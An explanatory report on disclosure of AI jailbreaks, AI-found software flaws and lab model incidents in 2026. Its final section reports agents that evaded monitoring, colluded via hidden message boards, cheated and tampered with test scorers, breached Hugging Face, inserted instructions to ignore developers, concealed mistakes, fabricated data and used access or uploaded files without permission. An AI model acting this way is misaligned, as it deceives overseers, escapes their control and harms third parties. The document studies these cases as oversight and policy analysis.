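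Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to judge jailbreaks, since neither labs nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

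Anyone can use this channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. These terms closely resemble coordinated disclosure for software, but Anthropic does not pay for the reports. To be paid for a jailbreak, a researcher still has to work on biology and accept the stricter terms.

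### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework scores a report

Anthropic also published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. To assign a level, Anthropic scores four factors and adds up the results:

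- capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools)
- breadth (how many kinds of target or attack it works for)
- ease of weaponisation (how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into an attack)
- discoverability (how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method)

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score determines a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. An assessor might raise it because the problem will take a long time to fix or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

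Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used program for recording what software does. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and made it find this flaw when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been substantial. The method would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only for Log4Shell, and zero for discoverability if it had taken months of specialist work and a trusted researcher had kept it confidential. The total might then have seemed too low, but an assessor could have raised the level because the model had found a new, critical flaw in software that many organisations used.

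The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today. Log4Shell is public and every security scanner can detect it, so the attacker would gain nothing. The score would change because the tools available to everyone else have improved, even though the model would do the same thing.

Anthropic's scores can change as a method spreads or other tools catch up, unlike the usual CVSS scores for software flaws, which cover only a flaw's innate features. These changes should help a lab decide what to fix first, but everyone who uses a score also needs to know its date. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses the new proposal, drawing on two decades of experience with CVSS and similar systems.

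The moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger, as it does with capability thresholds. By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so their jailbreak would probably have scored at or near CJS-0. That score may well be right, but the government had already reacted much more strongly than it would suggest when Anthropic wrote the draft, so the company had an interest in a scale that gave such cases a low score.

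None of the four factors directly measures how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. Breadth refers to attacks, so a method is not rated higher for working on six labs' models. An assessor could raise the final level to account for this, but a clearinghouse would probably want a separate measure, because it has to contact the affected labs.

By November the Frontier Model Forum had released the first version of its own framework, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. It is meant to give developers a common method for rating ways around cybersecurity safeguards. The framework partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's request for shared grading rules, but it does not cover biology, where the labs pay for jailbreaks but keep their detailed grading private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also had an independent judge in mind, and the Forum is an industry body.

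### Why biological reports have stricter terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open cyber channel to outside pressure, not to a difference in how severe the risk is. The timing supports them, because Anthropic announced the channel in the same post as the end of the suspension, when it badly needed to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. If cyber reports were naturally suited to open terms, other labs should have adopted such terms too, but in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging them to follow Anthropic's example.

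Differences between biology and cybersecurity could justify different reporting terms. When a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, defenders can use what it found to fix the flaw. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon help defenders much less, for the reason Shevlane and Dafoe gave about vaccine-resistant viruses. Researchers can also demonstrate many cyber jailbreaks on old, already patched flaws, while a convincing biological demonstration may remain dangerous for years.

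Severity can therefore explain why labs want stricter control over biological prompts and answers. It does not explain why, even after a lab has fixed a jailbreak, a researcher is not allowed to mention that it existed, or why grading rules should be secret when a lab could publish them without the test questions. Outside pressure better explains when the cyber channel opened and why so few labs offer one.

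That explanation still depends mostly on one company and one crisis. Anthropic had worked with HackerOne for years and might have opened a cyber channel anyway as its models became better at hacking. The explanation would look weaker if a lab adopted similar terms for biological reports without a government order or a public scandal.

### Sending one report to several labs

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in their 2026 survey that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models. Reporting forms are also hard to reuse. One from the non-profit MITRE has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for software flaws has seven, and most forms don't ask systematically for the model's version or how the user accessed it.

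FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool whose developers first consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including several labs. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw or incident, including harmful behaviour that no attacker caused. Users first answer three questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool refers the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

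A basic FLARE-AI report requires only six fields, though users can fill in up to 30. The tool produces a machine-readable file and suggests who should receive it. Users can download the report and send it themselves, or select recipients and have the tool deliver it. By default, the tool keeps no central copy, which avoids creating a collection of reports on unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

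Reports can go to CERT/CC, among other recipients, through its online platform VINCE. Specialists there review the report and, if they think it necessary, contact the developers of the affected models and the companies that build products on them. They can also assign the flaw a standard public identification number and publish a note about it. Lauren McIlvenny, who works at CERT/CC's parent institute and advised the project, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report a flaw in one model usually do not check whether other vendors' models have it too. CERT/CC would do that checking.

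FLARE-AI provides part of the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, but without the bounties or common grading. Labs can also decline to cooperate. When it launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had already found. These sessions helped improve the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

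The government's side of the system has since changed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September. The *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) says that anyone who wants CISA to act must use the new platform after 17 November, though people can still use the older one to reach CERT/CC. A researcher may therefore need to check which platform a report went to.

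Sending a biological jailbreak to many recipients also makes it more likely to leak. It would be safer to first send a short notice that a universal jailbreak exists, with a list of the models it affects. The prompt and answers could then go only to the people who have to reproduce the problem.

Labs can also share such information directly under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab that received a biological jailbreak could warn the others this way without releasing the researcher from a non-disclosure agreement. Public evidence that members use the agreement is lacking, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much they share. Labs may be exchanging jailbreaks privately, in which case Longpre and colleagues' survey would find little evidence of it. The forum could publish how many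 warnings its members exchange each year, and how quickly they act on them, without revealing any prompts.

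## Disclosing software flaws that AI models find, 2025 to 2026

When an AI lab's model finds a flaw in another organisation's software, the lab has to decide whom to warn, in what order, and how long to keep the flaw secret. Its role is different when somebody reports a jailbreak, because it then has to repair its own product, as a software vendor would.

In June 2025, OpenAI first published rules for disclosing software flaws that AI models find. The company expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025).

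### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in both commercial and open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. OpenAI may find a flaw through an AI agent, a human researcher or its own everyday use of a product. It then follows these steps:

1. Staff confirm that the flaw affects security and describe its impact, the affected versions and, where possible, how to reproduce it.
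2. A security engineer reviews the report. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews it.
3. A programme manager keeps the records and deals with the vendor.
4. OpenAI sends the report privately, usually through the vendor's own procedure. It avoids public bug trackers and generally does not take part in bounty programmes.
5. A member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected software and, if so, brings in the relevant internal teams.
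6. OpenAI decides whether and when to publish.

The fifth step lets OpenAI protect itself before other users know about the flaw. Anyone who found a flaw would probably do the same, but a lab whose models find many flaws gets this advantage far more often than an individual researcher does.

OpenAI does not commit to a publication deadline. It may publish if the vendor agrees, if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the law requires it. It may also publish if contacting the vendor seems futile, if the vendor has not acted diligently or probably won't, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest. A version of the policy dated August 2025 listed only three grounds, though it already allowed OpenAI to publish if a vendor did not reply. By September, OpenAI could also inform government agencies without the vendor's consent.

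This flexibility helps when a flaw is hard to fix. But vendors cannot tell how long they have, and outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has waited too long. Vendors still face the pressure that Schneier thought they needed, but it depends on how diligent OpenAI thinks each one is.

### Shorter deadlines at Google and Anthropic

Google's Project Zero and Anthropic do set deadlines, and both announced shorter ones in November 2026. Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule with a policy it calls Full X, under which it publishes a flaw's details X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The table compares the three policies.

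| | OpenAI | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | Not fixed | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Attackers already use the flaw | May publish | 7 days | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
| Vendor needs longer | OpenAI decides | 14 more days if a fix is progressing, longer for unusually complex repairs | No extension, with rare exceptions for hardware |
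| Vendor has released a fix | Not fixed | Usually 30 more days before full technical details | Publication date stays the same |
| Vendor does not reply | May publish | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | Publication at the deadline |

At first, Full X will publish any flaw that a vendor fixes in under 60 days later than the old rule did. It will publish a flaw fixed on day 83 earlier, on day 90 instead of day 113, which leaves users a week to install the fix.

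Both companies shortened their deadlines because other people are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. If that chance were 0.1% a day (an invented figure), it would add up to about 9% over 90 days. If AI models raised the daily chance to 1%, the total would be about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30. A shorter embargo gives an attacker less time to exploit a flaw that users don't know about, but if the fix isn't ready, publication reveals the flaw to other attackers too.

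In at least one prominent case, two security firms found the same flaw independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and that Wiz also found it. The organisations involved spent about two months on repairs and protections, roughly twice Anthropic's new deadline, although Anthropic can allow more time in exceptional cases.

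Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team will no longer wait an extra 30 days after a fix to publish the details. The team argues that keeping them secret gives users a false sense of safety, because an attacker with a language model can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. Anthropic still thinks a 30-day wait is useful. Google's argument seems stronger for open-source software, because anybody can compare the code before and after the fix.

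Google and Anthropic also disagree about severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes the team's view that a flaw's severity affects its impact on users but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but maintainers with limited time still need to decide which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws gives them a reason to fix those first. However, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally lets the maintainer settle disputes over severity, and a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate.

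Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden move to a 30-day deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. They also expected to have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones. In response, Project Zero delayed the change until 2028.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, but did not release it to the public. Organisations that secure critical software got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The US Defense Department also used Mythos to find and fix software flaws across the government, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

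Confidentiality agreements at first limited what partners could share. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that partners had asked for the agreements and that the company later changed them to let key information spread. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most of them.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high. It counts discoveries, so it doesn't measure how much safer the software has become.

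Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow, because the company publishes figures for each stage. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models up to 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
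| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for all 37,966 because Anthropic prioritised findings that looked critical or highly severe. Anthropic also hired the firms, and their count includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers may never fix. The findings that Anthropic reported directly did not get the same independent check. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact, but a released fix protects only the users who install it.

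Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the details, so that outsiders can check its claims later without unfixed flaws being revealed. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches the published one. A match does not show that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic has been slow to enforce its deadlines. In June VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic was still holding overdue reports of critical and high-severity flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. Waiting may have protected users, but maintainers who saw the old deadline pass without consequences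 may doubt that Anthropic will enforce the new one.

### Can maintainers keep up?

Anthropic has reported software flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 fixes as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 3,491 more reports, about 149 a week, and learned of 532 more fixes, about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no new reports. Some of the reports may be false or not worth fixing, and many were recent, so the true delay could be much shorter.

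Suppose a project's volunteers have 30 hours a week and receive 10 reports a week from a lab. Each report takes two hours to check. Eight of the ten are real, and each real flaw takes another five hours to fix. That adds up to 60 hours of work a week, so the volunteers can deal with only five of the reports, and the backlog grows by five a week.

| What the lab sends each week | Hours of work | Reports waiting after 12 weeks |
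|---|---|---|
| 10 reports, 8 of them real | 60 | 60 |
| 8 real reports | 56 | About 45 |
| 8 real reports with fixes that take one hour to finish | 24 | 0 |

Removing the false reports helps only a little, because most of the work is repairing real flaws. Good fixes help much more, if maintainers can trust them enough to check them quickly.

A longer deadline would not solve the problem either. If the volunteers take the original ten reports in order, then after about a month a new report waits more than 30 days, and after about three months it waits more than 90. They could instead check all ten reports, which takes 20 hours, and spend the remaining ten hours on the two worst flaws. This works as long as no more than two flaws a week are serious.

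The lab could also send only five reports a week. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. Limiting the pace keeps unanswered reports from piling up, but the other flaws stay on the lab's own list, where no disclosure deadline applies. Anthropic says it and its partners have already confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report.

Security researchers disagree about how badly maintainers are coping. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31.

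Her figures are encouraging, but they cover only Project Zero's reports, which maintainers may put first because of the deadline. They also provide little evidence about what happens when several labs send reports to the same project. VulnCheck had already counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

Finding flaws has also become cheap compared with repairing them. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It found 948 potential issues, for less than $1,300 each, and also prepared fixes. Somebody still has to check that each issue is real and that its fix doesn't break something else.

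OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, in which engineers review flaws found by AI and help software maintainers write fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* notes that one participant is cURL, a data transfer tool whose founder, Daniel Stenberg, is a prominent critic of the flood of AI-generated reports.

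Deadlines and extra engineers do little for software that nobody supports any more. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists these old systems among the growing risks. Users may have to disconnect or replace them, and publishing the flaws may be the only way to let users know.

### Who gets the strongest models first

The main argument for restricting access to a model like Mythos is that defenders need time. Because an attacker can do damage with one flaw while a defender has to repair many, releasing the model to both at once favours the attacker. Attackers are already building similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* mentions that Google found an exposed server with software for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks.

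A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws during it. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Glasswing partners that repair their own products may have done much better, since they rely on paid staff rather than volunteers. Without figures for their repairs, it is hard to judge how much the restriction achieved.

The objection is that a private company decides who is protected first. An organisation outside the programme may run equally important software but have to wait for somebody else to find the flaws in it. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three tiers of access, with different checks for each. Open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first tier. The least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations authorised to test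 systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together. The government's role adds some public oversight, but only from one country, and the export controls in June had already shown that the US could cut off vetted defenders abroad.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which began in May 2026, is more open. CyberScoop described it as a direct challenge to Anthropic's tight restrictions on Mythos. In August OpenAI added two tiers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red gives approved researchers tools for offensive testing. OpenAI has also offered $1 billion in credits, with priority for defenders with few resources, such as water and electricity systems, local governments and community banks (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Commits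 $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). Giving these groups priority partly addresses the complaint that protection goes to well-connected companies, but OpenAI still chooses the recipients.

Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics company and studies security as a hobby, told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photograph of his driving licence. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to check some code he had examined before, and within two hours it found a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it. A programme limited to large organisations would have excluded him, but requiring a photograph of a licence would not stop many attackers. Justicz thinks OpenAI has since made Blue less useful for finding flaws. Some security professionals complain that such limits hold them back while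 attackers can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

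## Incidents caused by the labs' own models in 2026, and how they were disclosed

A lab's models can harm outsiders even when nobody outside the lab has access to them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) In September, outside researchers revealed that other OpenAI agents had been using a German website as a message board. No human attacker took part in either incident, and people outside OpenAI were the first to make both public.

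### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability and intended each agent to work alone. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in an outside review, roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period under review.

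METR (2026), which also took part, reports that the agents set up a message board on 8 July and began joint projects to cheat on the test, some of which aimed to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. It dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July and says the activity wound down on 12 July as many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI said the agents reached limited private data (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It described the breach as the most severe case of its kind to date.

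Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Labs run such tests to find out what a model can do, so they can't safely base their precautions on a guess about its capabilities.

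OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood, but it set the terms of their review. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the review covered only about a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The reviewers had a few days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI redacted some figures from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

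Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, one of the graders of the AI Safety Index, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the labs for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. The review was still useful, because the reviewers published embarrassing findings, including the number of agents involved. But it can't show how far the problem extended beyond the week that OpenAI chose.

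### The posts on a German wiki

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues first documented the second case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September. Willison (2026) described their report a few hours later in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The researchers worked with a group called the Nightingale Collective and used the edit history of DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, to rebuild pages that its moderators had deleted.

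DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 new posts, while Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June the agents began addressing one another, pooling test answers and sharing ways to get around restrictions and hide their activity. When the moderators began deleting pages that month, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

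About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence of a link to the company because anyone can choose a name. The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

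OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. It called the posts an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already made public, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. It did not say when it had learned of the posts. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not contradict the allegation about executives.

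By 9 September researchers had identified a dozen websites that were not in the original report, and Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that agents had been active both before and after the period it described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for further sites. The volunteers had to work from public traces, though OpenAI could presumably have looked up the same information in its own logs.

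### Threat models without a human attacker

Most of the labs' threat models start with somebody who wants to cause harm, such as a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service. An analyst starting there would probably have found nobody who wanted to attack a dormant wiki. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and the wiki could help them do so. An analyst therefore has to ask which systems could help a model with its task, including systems the model isn't supposed to use.

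For a model to cause harm, it has to attempt something forbidden, the barriers around it have to fail, and nobody must stop it in time. Suppose the chances of these in a single run are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. Multiplied together, they give a 1 in 200,000 chance of an incident per run, so a lab that runs a million agents a year should still expect five incidents.

These invented figures also depend on the runs being independent, which they weren't in either incident. If one agent finds a gap and tells 1,200 others, the second step is no longer unlikely for any of them. The same problem arises with a universal jailbreak.

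Both incidents also happened during training or testing. Most of the safeguards in safety frameworks apply when a model is released, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Tests of dangerous abilities pose a particular problem because testers often remove the safeguards on purpose. A lab that does this has to protect outsiders from the test.

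Many security experts think that basic security controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was both insufficient controls at OpenAI and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

The experts have a good point about Hugging Face, where OpenAI intended the test to be sealed off. Their point is weaker for the wiki, because OpenAI had authorised those agents to use the web, though not to write on it. A stricter rule might have blocked the posts, but a lab can hardly block everything if it wants agents to do useful work online. The more access an agent needs for its job, the more the lab has to rely on the agent behaving well.

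### How long the public waited

The table gives the known dates for several incidents. The dates for OpenAI's smaller cases come mostly from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In the last OpenAI case, which Press Trust of India reported in September, an agent accessed the internet without authorisation during training. Anthropic's row comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A dash means no date is given here.

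| Company and case | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, file uploaded so that a model could cite it | October 2025 or January 2026 | 25 May | 16 September | 114 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From 24 May | OpenAI did not say | 4 September | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol concealing mistakes | During training | 9 July | 16 September | 69 |
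| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 to 12 July | 20 July | By 23 July | 3 at most |
| OpenAI, unreleased model altering its instructions | – | 9 August | 16 September | 38 |
| OpenAI, internet access during training | 20 September | – | By 25 September | 5 at most |
| Anthropic, breaches of three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | – |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported similar incidents months after they happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among OpenAI's admissions.

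OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach within days, but the victim had already announced the attack. Three cases that no outsider is known to have noticed took between 38 and 114 days to be disclosed. This fits Schneier's point that companies act faster under the threat of publication. The breach was also much more serious than the other three cases, which could also explain the difference.

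Discovering an incident can take as long as disclosing it. The uploaded file in the first row went unnoticed for at least 16 weeks, even if the upload took place at the end of January. A disclosure deadline that runs from the date of discovery does not shorten this part of the delay.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary reporting procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it had several cases to report together, or had included them in the system card for a new model.

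Misalignment here means behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a suspected case and ask for it to be published. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to disclose it publicly. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can raise it with senior leaders.

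OpenAI's criteria for publication are fairly loose. It wants to share cases that could reveal a weakness in its safeguards, challenge an assumption about how models behave or help other developers anticipate a problem. It favours publication when unsure how important a case is, and is willing to publish before it has fixed the behaviour. It doesn't promise to publish every odd output, and it says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

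Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks for flagged cases:

| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notifying third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed date |

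The first two periods are targets. OpenAI may publish an early notice while it is still investigating, and may delay details for security or legal reasons or because of its disclosure obligations to others. Each published report should explain what happened, what harm resulted, how OpenAI discovered the incident and what it will do next.

The willingness to publish before a fix clearly departs from coordinated disclosure. A report that a model invented some figures gives attackers very little, so it needs an embargo less than a report of a software flaw does. A report that reveals how an agent escaped its test environment would help them more, and OpenAI's exception for security allows it to withhold such details.

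### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Two concern the summaries a model writes of its progress so that it can continue a long task.

- An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra put new instructions into its summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to conceal its mistakes and to invent missing historical data.
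- A model used an exposed access key without permission while looking up earnings in a California county. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. In one case a model had correctly answered a question about lakes, but needed a web page to cite.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software repository as a message board.
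- A group of agents put a workbook on public hosting services to share it among themselves, although their instructions allowed only local files.

None of these incidents did damage on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. But an agent that uploads a harmless workbook might also upload a company's payroll. The message board resembles those in the two larger incidents, which suggests agents had found this kind of cooperation useful in several settings.

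OpenAI rightly warned readers not to treat the reports as a measure of how often misalignment occurs. The lack of rates is the reports' main weakness as evidence. The 27 altered summaries could have come from 1,000, a rate of 2.7%, or from 10 million, a rate of about 1 in 370,000. A lab choosing which risks to work on would want to know which is closer to the truth, and whether the rate is rising with each new model. OpenAI could publish approximate rates without helping attackers.

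### Applying the framework to the two cases

OpenAI says that the Hugging Face breach would have gone to the largest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework would not have set a date for disclosure, and an early notice would have been optional.

The wiki posts are harder to classify. They affected a third party, the wiki's owners and moderators, which again suggests the largest track. But OpenAI called them similar to cases it had already disclosed, which might justify one of the quicker tracks. The next table shows what the two deadlines would have been if counted from the day OpenAI discovered each case. For the wiki posts, it uses an assumed discovery date of 31 July, about a week after the two months of activity that Nolan describes would have ended.

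| Case | Discovery | 6 business days | 12 business days | Actual disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File uploaded for a citation | 25 May | 2 June | 10 June | 16 September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol concealing mistakes | 9 July | 17 July | 27 July | 16 September |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 28 July | 5 August | By 23 July |
| German wiki | 31 July (assumed) | 10 August | 18 August | 4 September, by outsiders |
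| Unreleased model altering its instructions | 9 August | 17 August | 25 August | 16 September |

The framework would have made the most difference in the smaller cases. Under it, OpenAI would have reported the uploaded file about three months earlier, even on the slower of the two tracks with deadlines. OpenAI would also have disclosed the wiki posts before the researchers did, if it had put them on one of those tracks and had learned of them before 19 August.

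The weakness is that the most serious cases have no deadline. Complex investigations take longer, and a company that publishes too soon may get the facts wrong, but OpenAI could promise a short notice within a fixed time and a full report later. It did something similar in the Hugging Face incident without any framework, acknowledging its role within three days and publishing its technical report in August.

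Third parties also need the information sooner than the public does. The owner of a wiki can't clean it up or check for other damage until someone tells them what happened. OpenAI's largest track allows for notifying third parties, and a deadline for doing so would be much easier to meet than a deadline for completing an investigation.

In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, within five business days. This is encouraging, but one prompt report during intense public attention is little evidence of how promptly OpenAI will report incidents once the attention fades.

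### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Nolan, they have 15 days to do so, or two days for the most severe incidents. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 22 July or 4 August to report the Hugging Face breach, depending on its severity. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

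California's SB 53 sets similar deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| | OpenAI's framework | EU rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Misalignment that OpenAI thinks worth sharing | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
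| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The state |
| Usual limit | 6 or 12 business days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Gravest cases | No fixed date | 2 days | 24 hours |
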